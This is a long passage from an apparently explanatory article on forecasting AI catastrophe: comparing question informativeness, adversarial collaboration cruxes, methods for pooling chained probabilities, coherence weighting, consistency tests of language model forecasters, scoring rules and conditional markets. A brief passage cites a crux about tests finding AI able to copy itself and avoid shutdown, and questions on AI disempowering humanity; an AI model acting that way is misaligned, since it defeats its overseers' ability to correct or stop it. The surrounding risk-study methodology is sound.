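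Dramatic events can score badly because they are unlikely. If C had a 0.1% chance of happening but would raise the probability of catastrophe from 4% to 50%, its score would be about 0.6%. A nearly certain event also scores badly, because its arrival barely changes the forecast.

### Nine times more informative

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times more informative (p = 0.025). For those resolving between 2050 and 2070 the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

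The scores were low in absolute terms. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths that draw an ineffective response, scored 6.3% on average. The question about AI taking away ordinary rights scored 3.5%, and the best question from the websites scored 0.28%.

With eight forecasters, a single person can determine the result. The researchers note that the question about ordinary rights owed its high average partly to one strongly positive opinion, and that for every question at least one respondent learned little or nothing from the answer. The comparison also somewhat favored the new questions, because the same eight people who scored them had earlier made the quick judgments that helped select them, while the website questions only had to be popular. The advantage may have been small, because the quick judgments were a poor filter. The question that eventually scored highest had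 failed this screening, and the researchers added it back later.

The scores also depend on people predicting how they would react to news, and nobody has yet checked whether they would react that way. The researchers propose to follow up as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

A separate group of 11 experts, who put extinction by 2100 at 17% on average, answered random subsets of the questions. Both groups ranked the question about ordinary rights first among those for 2030. A yes answer would multiply the superforecasters' probability of extinction by about 13, from 0.25% to a little over 3%, and the experts' by only 1.9, to about 32%. The experts' estimate could not rise 13-fold, because even six times 17% exceeds 100%. The researchers report that experts tended to learn more from questions about advanced capabilities and whether alignment had succeeded, and superforecasters from questions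 about concrete harm.

Experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with such a warning as without one, which a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study found odd. A frightening incident might make governments and companies act, as several of Carlsmith's reviewers hoped. But it would also be evidence that AI is dangerous and poorly controlled, and these experts apparently gave that more weight than any benefit from the alarm. Their answer is no reason to think that suppressing the incident would make anyone safer.

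### How much early indicators could settle

The Forecasting Research Institute had already looked for early events that might bring optimists and pessimists closer together. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its staff recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were worried about catastrophe. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried expert spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and proposed cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their minds.

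| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The worried experts would worry somewhat less if years of further progress produced no such finding. Even so, participants' answers implied that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage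 points between a typical pair from the two groups, or 5%.

The rules of probability explain part of this. P(U | C) cannot exceed P(U) / P(C), so a sceptic at 0.12% who gives an event a 10% chance can move to 1.2% at most if it happens. To reach the worried experts' 20%, the sceptic would have to see an event they consider no more than 0.6% likely. Any early event that would convert a sceptic must therefore be one they think very unlikely. Such events can still be useful, because the sceptic may be wrong about how likely they are.

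Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but adding up their separate effects would not give their combined effect. If METR finds AI seeking power, it is also more likely that AI can write and deploy other AI systems, so the second discovery would add less than it would alone. The Institute did not ask how the cruxes were related. The conditional trees do not provide an independent check, because their eight superforecasters had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration.

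The groups differed much less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried experts' was 2045. Much of their dispute is therefore about how quickly powerful AI would change the world once it exists, and an indicator that resolves in 2030 may be too early to test this.

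## Combining the chains of several people

A survey of 20 people about a six-link chain produces 120 probabilities, but readers usually want a single probability for the whole chain. An analyst can multiply the group's typical answer for each link, or multiply each person's own answers and then find the typical product, and the two results can differ several-fold.

In September 2022, the median probabilities that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave for Carlsmith's six links multiplied to about 0.9%, but the median of their overall estimates was 0.3%. In May 2023, the product was lower than the median overall estimate, at 0.2% compared with 1%.

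### Why a product of medians misleads

Here are three invented forecasters and a chain of two links:

| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Cleo | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 18% |

Multiplying the median probabilities for the links gives 81%, although two of the three people think the outcome has an 18% chance. Ana doubts the second link and Ben doubts the first, but the median for each link reflects the higher estimates of the other two people.

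If Cleo instead gives both links 20%, the median for each link falls to 20%, and the product of the medians falls to 4%. The median of the three people's products is still 18%. Cleo's change alone moves the product of medians from far above this typical view to far below it.

The superforecasters' answers from September 2022 resemble those in the table. Of the 20 who gave a number for every link, 11 put at least one link below 10%. But they doubted different links, so no link's median was below 13.5%. Multiplying each person's six answers together gives products with a median of 0.14%. The published 0.3% is higher partly because a few forecasters stated overall figures well above their own products. Explaining the reversal in May 2023 would require the individual answers from that round, but the second version of the example shows how such a reversal could happen.

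Arithmetic means have a similar problem. For two links with probabilities p and q, averaged across people:

mean of (p × q) = (mean of p) × (mean of q) + covariance of p and q.

The covariance between two links is positive when people who give one a high probability also tend to give the other a high probability. Kokotajlo's probability was higher than Garfinkel's for all six of Carlsmith's links. Multiplying each person's six probabilities gives 44% for Kokotajlo and 0.4% for Garfinkel, which average 22%. Averaging their probabilities for each link first and then multiplying gives 7.7%.

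Averaging each link separately goes wrong because it weights everyone equally on every link. Suppose one forecaster gives A 90% and B, given A, 80%, while another gives 10% and 20%. The average probability of A is 50%, and the average probability of A and B together is (72% + 2%) / 2 = 37%. The combined probability of B given A is therefore 37 / 50, or 74%, much closer to the first forecaster's 80% than to the second's 20%. If A happens, the first forecaster deserves more weight on what follows, having given A the higher probability. Multiplying within each person's chain before combining people applies this weighting automatically.

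### Median, mean or odds

The analyst still has to choose how to combine the products. Six of Carlsmith's reviewers in the earlier table gave a number for every link. Their products are 44% (Kokotajlo), 30% (Lifland), 3.5% (Tarsney), 2.3% (the software engineer), 0.4% (Garfinkel) and 0.00002% (Thorstad).

| Rule | All six | Without Thorstad | If Thorstad's product were exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
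| Median | 2.9% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Arithmetic mean | 13% | 16% | 13% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | 6.1% | 0% |

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each of the n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the nth root of the product and converts the result back to a probability.

The median depends little on how extreme the extreme answers are, which is useful here because a change of response scale can move a very small probability by orders of magnitude. But the median also discards information, since Kokotajlo and Lifland could both have said 99% without changing it.

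The arithmetic mean is the right rule for someone who thinks one of the forecasters is right but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it with the example of two experts who give 10% and 1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. When most answers are small, though, the highest ones almost determine the arithmetic mean. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's answers make up 92% of the total in the table, and replacing Thorstad's 1 in five million with 1 in 10,000 would barely change the mean.

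The geometric mean of odds treats the gap between 1% and 0.01% as a large disagreement. It also gives the same result whether people update on evidence before or after pooling, because news that should triple everyone's odds triples the pooled odds too. The arithmetic mean of probabilities lacks this property. The geometric mean of odds has also tended to do better in comparisons on resolved forecasting questions, although such questions are very different from a chain of claims about 2070.

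The weakness of the geometric mean of odds is that one very confident sceptic can outweigh everyone else. One critic imagined two surveyors inspecting a holiday flat. One gives it a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and the other 1 in 10 trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 3 million, but few people would sleep there. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the whole mean zero. This happens with the 20 superforecasters, one of whom gave disempowerment a figure listed as 0.0%. Without that person, the group's geometric mean is about 0.05%.

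Some analysts replace zeros and other tiny answers with a minimum value, but the result then depends on the minimum they choose. Raising Thorstad's product to 0.01% would increase the geometric mean for the six reviewers from 0.8% to 2.2%, and raising it to 1% would increase the mean to 4.5%.

The arithmetic mean seems the safest of the three rules for deciding whether to guard against a catastrophe, because one person's near-certainty that it won't happen can't cancel another's serious concern. The choice of rule alone changes the reviewers' pooled figure from 0.8% to 13%, so a pooled figure means little unless each person's product is reported with it.

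### Froolow's simulation

In 2022 Froolow, a health economist, argued that people who multiply one average per link overlook how often the whole chain is very unlikely. Froolow surveyed 42 people, recruited mainly through online forums where AI risk is a common topic. The questions followed Carlsmith's links but were conditional on someone building AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and separated out-of-control AI from AI that people deliberately misuse.

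A computer program then picked one respondent's answer at random for each link, multiplied those answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found alien civilisations even though many estimates suggest there should be plenty.

In such a simulation, low picks affect the product more than high ones. Six links at 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product falls to 1.3%, because a probability cannot rise above 100% to make up for the low one.

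About half of the simulated products were below 3%, and roughly 5% were 50% or more. Froolow's headline figure was the geometric mean of the products' odds, which corresponds to a probability of 1.6%. Multiplying together the average answers for each link had given 18.7%.

Critics objected that the simulation treats the links as independent. It can combine an optimist's answer about alignment with a pessimist's answer about disempowerment, although the two people had different worlds in mind. Froolow replied that the correlations between answers were mostly small, and agreed that this was the likeliest place for a serious flaw. In the discussion that followed, Froolow also multiplied each respondent's own answers, without any mixing:

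| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers cuts the arithmetic mean by almost half and the geometric mean by about a third. Questions that respondents skipped may explain some of the drop, but the objection is clearly serious. Small correlations between pairs of links can add up over a whole chain.

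The choice of mean matters far more. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds divides the result by about 7.5 without mixing and by 6 with it, so most of the drop to 1.6% comes from this switch. Simulating the uncertainty alone can't lower the arithmetic mean, because the expected value of the product of independent picks equals the product of the average answers.

Froolow described the simulated products as possible worlds, some with low risk and some with high risk. On that reading, the arithmetic mean is correct. Suppose a coin toss decides between two boxes of 100 balls, one with 1 red ball and the other with 50. A ball drawn from the chosen box is red 25.5% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean of 1% and 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, and anyone who sold bets on red at that price would lose money on average.

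Froolow cared more about the spread than the headline estimate, and suggested that funders work harder to find out whether the real risk is low or high. That advice does not depend on the choice of mean. But the spread comes from disagreement among 42 people, so it does not show how likely a low-risk world is. If all 42 had given identical answers, the simulation would have shown no uncertainty, even if they knew very little.

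### Repairing incoherent answers

Pooling people's answers also combines any contradictions in them. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues had college students estimate the chances of simple and compound weather events. None of the students gave coherent estimates, but the researchers found coherent probabilities close to the students' own. In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi (2006) addressed the same problem for a panel of experts who judge overlapping sets of events.

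The repair replaces a person's answers with the nearest coherent set, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. For the forecaster who gave 30% to an American company building the first transformative AI, 20% to a Chinese company, and 40% to one or the other, the nearest coherent set is 26.7%, 16.7% and 43.3%, which spreads the 10-point discrepancy evenly across the three answers.

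This also helps with people who write 50% to mean "I don't know". Someone who gives 50% to each of those three claims ends up with 33%, 33% and 67%.

For sums like these, the repair always reduces the total squared error. Each possible outcome is a coherent set of answers made up of zeros and ones, and moving the forecaster's answers to the nearest coherent set brings them closer to every possible outcome. However, the guaranteed gain can be tiny. If neither company builds the first transformative AI, the forecaster's total squared error falls only from 0.290 to 0.287.

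Chains lack this guarantee because the probabilities of their links are multiplied. Suppose a forecaster gives A 50%, B given A 40%, and both together 30%, although the first two multiply to 20%. The nearest coherent answers are about 53%, 44% and 23%. These aren't guaranteed to be more accurate than the original answers, and adjusting to them treats all three originals as equally trustworthy. A forecaster who had thought hard about the links but only guessed the joint probability would do better to change only the joint probability.

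The order in which an analyst repairs and averages the answers can matter too. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu experts. Amira assigns 50% to a pandemic in a certain year and 10% to no pandemic, while Benito assigns 20% and 60%. If an analyst rescales each expert's answers to total 100% and then averages them, the probability of a pandemic is 54%. Averaging before rescaling gives 50%. With the smallest-squared-change repair and a simple average, both orders give 50%.

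Missing answers also make the chains harder to combine. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) points out that ordinary averaging requires every expert to give coherent probabilities and answer every question. Wallace gave no answer for the catastrophe link, and one superforecaster gave none for alignment difficulty.

### Giving coherent people more weight

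The analyst can also give more weight to people whose answers needed less repair. A common weight is e^(−βd), where d is the distance between a person's answers and the nearest coherent set, and the analyst chooses β. With β = 10, a person at a distance of 0.02 counts about six times as much as one at 0.2. Setting β to 0 weights everyone equally.

Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, combined repair with weighting and reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the data, in which 58 psychology students judged groups of related statements on 60 topics. The statements in one group were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. When everyone's judgements were repaired,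 weighting by coherence reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights.

The gains were larger when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Someone who knows the answer will be coherent even 60 questions later, while someone who guessed will probably have forgotten the earlier number. When the statements come one after another, anyone who can add can make their probabilities coherent. A student's coherence on other topics was a poor guide to their accuracy on a given topic. Heavy weighting sometimes made the results worse by favouring people who were coherent, certain and wrong.

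Collins and colleagues found that weighting also helped with conditional probabilities. They used data from 2,858 people who estimated how likely turtles with certain genes were to belong to one of two species. But in that task coherent reasoning led to the correct answers, because they followed from the given numbers by Bayes' theorem, whereas the probability that APS systems are hard to align can't be calculated this way.

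Carlsmith's questionnaire is poorly suited to weighting people by coherence. Most people's overall probabilities matched the product of their link probabilities, so their weights would hardly differ, and Kokotajlo would be penalised for deliberately departing from his product. A survey designed for weighting would ask for the links and the overall probability on different days.

### Consistency checks on language models

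Language models might substitute for scarce experts. They are easier to test for consistency than people because they can answer thousands of linked questions without remembering their earlier answers. Researchers can check consistency without knowing outcomes, so they can already test probabilities for claims about 2070.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasts from eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, followed ten rules of probability. Two of these were the chain rule for two claims and for three. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. A violation counted as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving two rival candidates chances of winning that add up to 110%.

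OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the two-claim chain rule in 41% of cases built from forecasting websites and 66% of those built from news articles. For three claims, it failed in 30% and 54% of cases, respectively.

The researchers then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate:

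| Rule | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its opposite total 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chain rule, two claims | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain rule, three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The chain rule may be more informative because it is harder to satisfy without reasoning about the questions. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the first check but fails the chain rule, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. However, the correlations come from a small set of models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues forced a model's answers to be more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

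Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used a stricter test, searching for the most profitable combination of bets across all of a model's answers. They asked 15 models about the next day's returns on various stocks, with 14 overlapping questions for each. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and accuracy were closely correlated (0.91).

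Andrews and Sarkar ran further tests on the most coherent of these models. Questions that linked two stocks or several days made it less coherent, and so did an irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. For returns two to ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was three to four times as large as for the next day. Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. As with the students, answers were more coherent when given together, so researchers should ask the questions together to get coherent forecasts and separately to test the forecaster.

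Training a model to be accurate also seems to make it more consistent. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes a study in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, which the training did not target.

Making a model consistent does less for its accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of correcting a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1:

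| Correction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Move the answers to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% |
| Average ten separate runs | −6.6% |
| Train a second model to reconcile the answers using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% |
| The same, but without the reasoning | −2.7% |

The second model gained most of its accuracy from seeing why the answers conflicted. A person reviewing an incoherent chain could do the same by asking which conflicting number has the weakest argument. However, Yuan and colleagues tested only opposites, sets of exclusive alternatives, and events that imply one another. They did not test the chain rule, so it is unclear whether the method would help with conditional probabilities.

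## Scoring forecasts that resolve late or never

Unlike coherence checks, accuracy scores require known outcomes, and many claims about AI won't resolve for decades, if ever. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to reward careful answers.

### Why honest answers score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim has probability p but states q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the claim comes true and q² if it doesn't, and Aldous (2019) gives its expected value:

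p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part comes from chance, and no answer can reduce it. The second part is zero only when q = p.

The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Here are the expected scores of someone who believes a claim has a 30% chance:

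| Stated probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

Under both proper rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A tournament that used absolute error would encourage anyone who thought a catastrophe less likely than not to call it impossible, because a forecast of 0% would give them the best expected score.

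### Scoring a whole chain

The log score suits chains because logarithms turn products into sums. Take the earlier example in which a forecaster gave three links 60%, 50% and 20%. If all three come true, the score is:

ln 0.06 = ln 0.6 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 = −0.51 − 0.69 − 1.61 = −2.81.

If the first link holds and the second fails, the log score is ln 0.6 + ln 0.5 = −1.20, the log of the 30% the forecaster gave that outcome. A coherent forecaster's total therefore doesn't depend on how finely the organiser divides the chain. Brier scores don't add up this way. If all three links hold, their separate Brier scores total 1.05, while a single forecast of 6% for all three scores 0.88.

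The Brier and log rules also penalize errors in small probabilities very differently. If someone believes a risk is 1% but states 0.0001%, their expected Brier score worsens by (0.01 − 0.000001)², or about 0.0001. Stating 40% when they believe 50% worsens it a hundred times as much. Under the log rule, understating the 1% risk worsens the expected score by 0.082, about four times as much as stating 40% instead of 50%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends log scoring for existential risks partly for this reason.

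However, the log rule's penalty for overconfidence comes entirely from the 1% of cases in which the event happens. In the other 99%, the person who said 0.0001% scores slightly better than the honest forecaster, so a single question about catastrophe will probably favor the overconfident forecast.

Some scholars would penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because missing a real danger is the worse mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would keep proper scoring rules and let policymakers weigh the stakes once they have honest forecasts. With a heavier penalty for underestimates, nobody could tell whether a high forecast reflected the forecaster's belief or the scoring rule.

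### Void links, missing payers and disputed outcomes

A conditional question is void if its condition fails. The forecaster then gets no score whatever they said, so voiding doesn't encourage dishonesty, but it does weaken the incentive to think. By Carlsmith's numbers, the chance that a link could be scored is 65% for incentives, 14% for disempowerment and 5.4% for catastrophe. By Thorstad's numbers, the chance for disempowerment is about 1 in 22,000, so a prize would give him almost no reason to spend time on that link. If he is right about the early links, no outcome will ever settle the dispute over the late ones.

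Delay weakens the incentive further. At 5% annual interest, a $100 prize due in 2070 is worth about $12 in 2026.

If the outcome is human extinction, nobody will be left to pay or collect a prize. A forecaster who cared only about the prize should answer 0%, because extinction hasn't happened in any world where someone pays out. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the XPT offered most of its prize money for things other than extinction forecasts, such as persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters and predictions of what other participants would say.

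Some links also lack an agreed test for whether they are true. People could know everything about the AI systems of 2070 and still disagree about whether safe ones had been "much harder" to build, as Carlsmith's third link requires. An organiser can appoint a judge to settle such questions. One XPT question depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. But Bostrom might use an unusually strict definition or say nothing, so these forecasts depend on his behaviour as well as on progress in AI.

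A future panel, as in LEAP's vote-share question, depends less on one person's habits, but its mistakes can hide differences between small probabilities. Suppose a panel gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. A forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance should expect the panel to say yes with probability 0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 5%, or 5.9%. A forecaster who gives it a 0.01% chance should answer 5.0%, which is less than one percentage point lower. A panel therefore suits alignment difficulty, where many estimates are in the middle of the scale, better than a link that many forecasters consider nearly impossible.

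### Predicting another team's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need an outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams, asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and pays more for closer predictions. Forecasters can get their scores within days, even on a question about 2100 or the effects of a policy that no government adopts.

*Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a coordination problem. If teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. But other answers can also be stable, in the sense that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people who win a prize only if they give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search,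 or 500 million after serious modelling, and each of these answers would be stable. The first two stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person will research the question carefully and expects careful research to lead everyone to the same number.

The paper's first experiment tested the method on questions with known answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They offered $100 prizes to the most accurate people in one group and to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's in another. In the third group, they awarded the prizes by lottery.

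| Prize depended on | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full range of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| A lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better. On best guesses, reciprocal scoring and rewarding the truth did about equally well (p = 0.40), and both beat the lottery group. On the full range, which added plausible high and low values for each quantity, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding the truth (p = 0.03).

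Paying people to match a skilled panel worked almost as well as paying them to be right. But the questions covered only the next few weeks, and everyone could look up recent values to start from, whereas forecasters of AI in 2070 have none.

In the second study, from August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters each predicted how 11 policies and two packages of policies would change American deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

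The forecasters agreed with one another, but their forecasts of total deaths were inaccurate. The median forecast with no new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021 alone. Their rankings of the policies could still have been good, and later research partly supported them. It also found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did little, but it found weaker evidence for the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single policy.

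### Whether rewarding agreement causes conformity

An obvious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it teaches people to repeat the majority view. In Karger, Monrad and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. The best answer is a weighted average:

(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

The model assumes that everyone receives equally good, unbiased evidence. Each person's own estimate is then their best guess of the others' average, so they do best by reporting it honestly. But suppose a forecaster puts the risk from AI at 20%, expects the others to say 2%, and gives matching them three times as much weight as matching the truth. The forecaster's best answer is (20% + 3 × 2%) / 4 = 6.5%. The method therefore encourages conformity whenever people expect others to disagree with them, as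 many forecasters of AI risk do.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about prediction markets that settle without anyone checking the outcome. These markets encourage truthful bids only if traders share a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence.

Private knowledge is another problem, because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't can expect to score better by leaving it out of the prediction. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't help when a forecaster works at an AI company and has seen a confidential result, because the other team can't find it by searching.

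An anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study provides some direct evidence of conformity. In it, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. On average they put the difference at only 15%, but both teams could read much the same research on the subject they were forecasting.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030, but it asked participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what experts and superforecasters would say, so they could give an unpopular forecast without lowering their reciprocal score. Experts and superforecasters did not converge during four months of discussion, so the scoring does not seem to have caused much conformity. However, this design did not directly reward participants for getting their own long-run forecasts right.

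Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to think catastrophe less likely. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares each group's median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 with that of the fifth of the group with the best reciprocal scores:

| Group | Everyone | Best-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
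| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The best-scoring fifth contained only 16 superforecasters and five experts. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. A person who assumes others share their views will score badly if those views are unusual, even if the views are correct. Small probabilities may add to this effect. If the XPT used squared distance, as the COVID-19 study did, predicting 0% when the superforecasters' median was 0.38% would count as a much smaller error than predicting 5%.

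The lower estimates of the best scorers are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. Reciprocal scores may still help organisers choose forecasters. Hadshar cites evidence that they correlate with accuracy on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether the correlation holds for questions about 2100. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include such measures among five kinds of evidence of forecasting skill that organisers can use when they can't wait for outcomes.

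### Conditional prediction markets

In the usual conditional market, a trader might pay 12 cents for a contract that pays $1 if A and B both happen and refunds the 12 cents if A doesn't. The price is an estimate of P(B | A), which is all a chain needs.

The difference between evidence and causation matters more for futarchy, Hanson's proposal that governments adopt the policies that conditional markets favour. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described the problem in 2015, and the debate revived in 2025. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives an example with two coins. The first lands heads 60% of the time. The second has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders can buy a contract on each coin that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. The organisers will toss only the coin with the more expensive contract and refund all bets on the other coin.

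Suppose everyone will learn a day before the market closes whether the trick coin always lands heads or always lands tails. A contract on it pays $1 if it always lands heads, but if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get a refund. The fair price x before the announcement therefore satisfies x = 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × x, so x is $1, even though the coin has only a 59% chance of landing heads. When someone ran this market with real traders, they bid the trick coin far above the other coin.

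In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are biased in this way when new information arrives between the price and the decision. He proposes letting insiders trade and making each decision immediately after the market sets the price. If the timing of the decision is uncertain, each round of trading could include "wait" as an option. A company board could do this when deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, but it would be harder for a government that spends years debating whether to license AI developers and learns more about AI throughout.

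*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* also offers a proof that changing the payouts can't solve the problem in general. Two traders can agree about every case in which a bet stands but disagree about the cases in which the market cancels it. They expect the same return from any bet, so they will bid the same amount even though their overall beliefs differ. Deciding by lottery would remove the bias, but *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that this works only by breaking the link between price and decision that the market was meant to provide.

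Manipulation is a further risk. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the worse option to win. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), a field experiment on the Manifold website, found that markets with more traders and more activity were harder to manipulate. A market on the fifth link of a chain would probably attract few traders, because they would expect to wait decades for a refund.

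*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes replacing refunds with a single market on every combination of decision and outcome. In a chain of claims, someone who doubts that APS systems will ever be feasible could then profit from being right instead of just getting a refund. But traders would still have to wait for the outcome, and a contract that pays out on extinction would still be worthless to its owner if extinction happened.

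## How accurate past forecasts about AI have been

Many forecasts of AI capabilities can now be checked, and most were too low. This record is directly relevant to the first claim in a chain like Carlsmith's, but much less clearly relevant to the later claims about alignment and loss of control.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest body of checked forecasts comes from the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. Participants made forecasts, wrote their reasons, and revised both in teams over four stages. They could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. They submitted their last updates on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

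| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the groups' probabilities differed by a factor of about eight for extinction from AI but only about two for a catastrophe from any cause.

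These estimates are not independent of Carlsmith's. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. One participant also recalled that about an eighth of their group had reused Carlsmith's chain with their own numbers.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results, including four in which AI progress beat expectations. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

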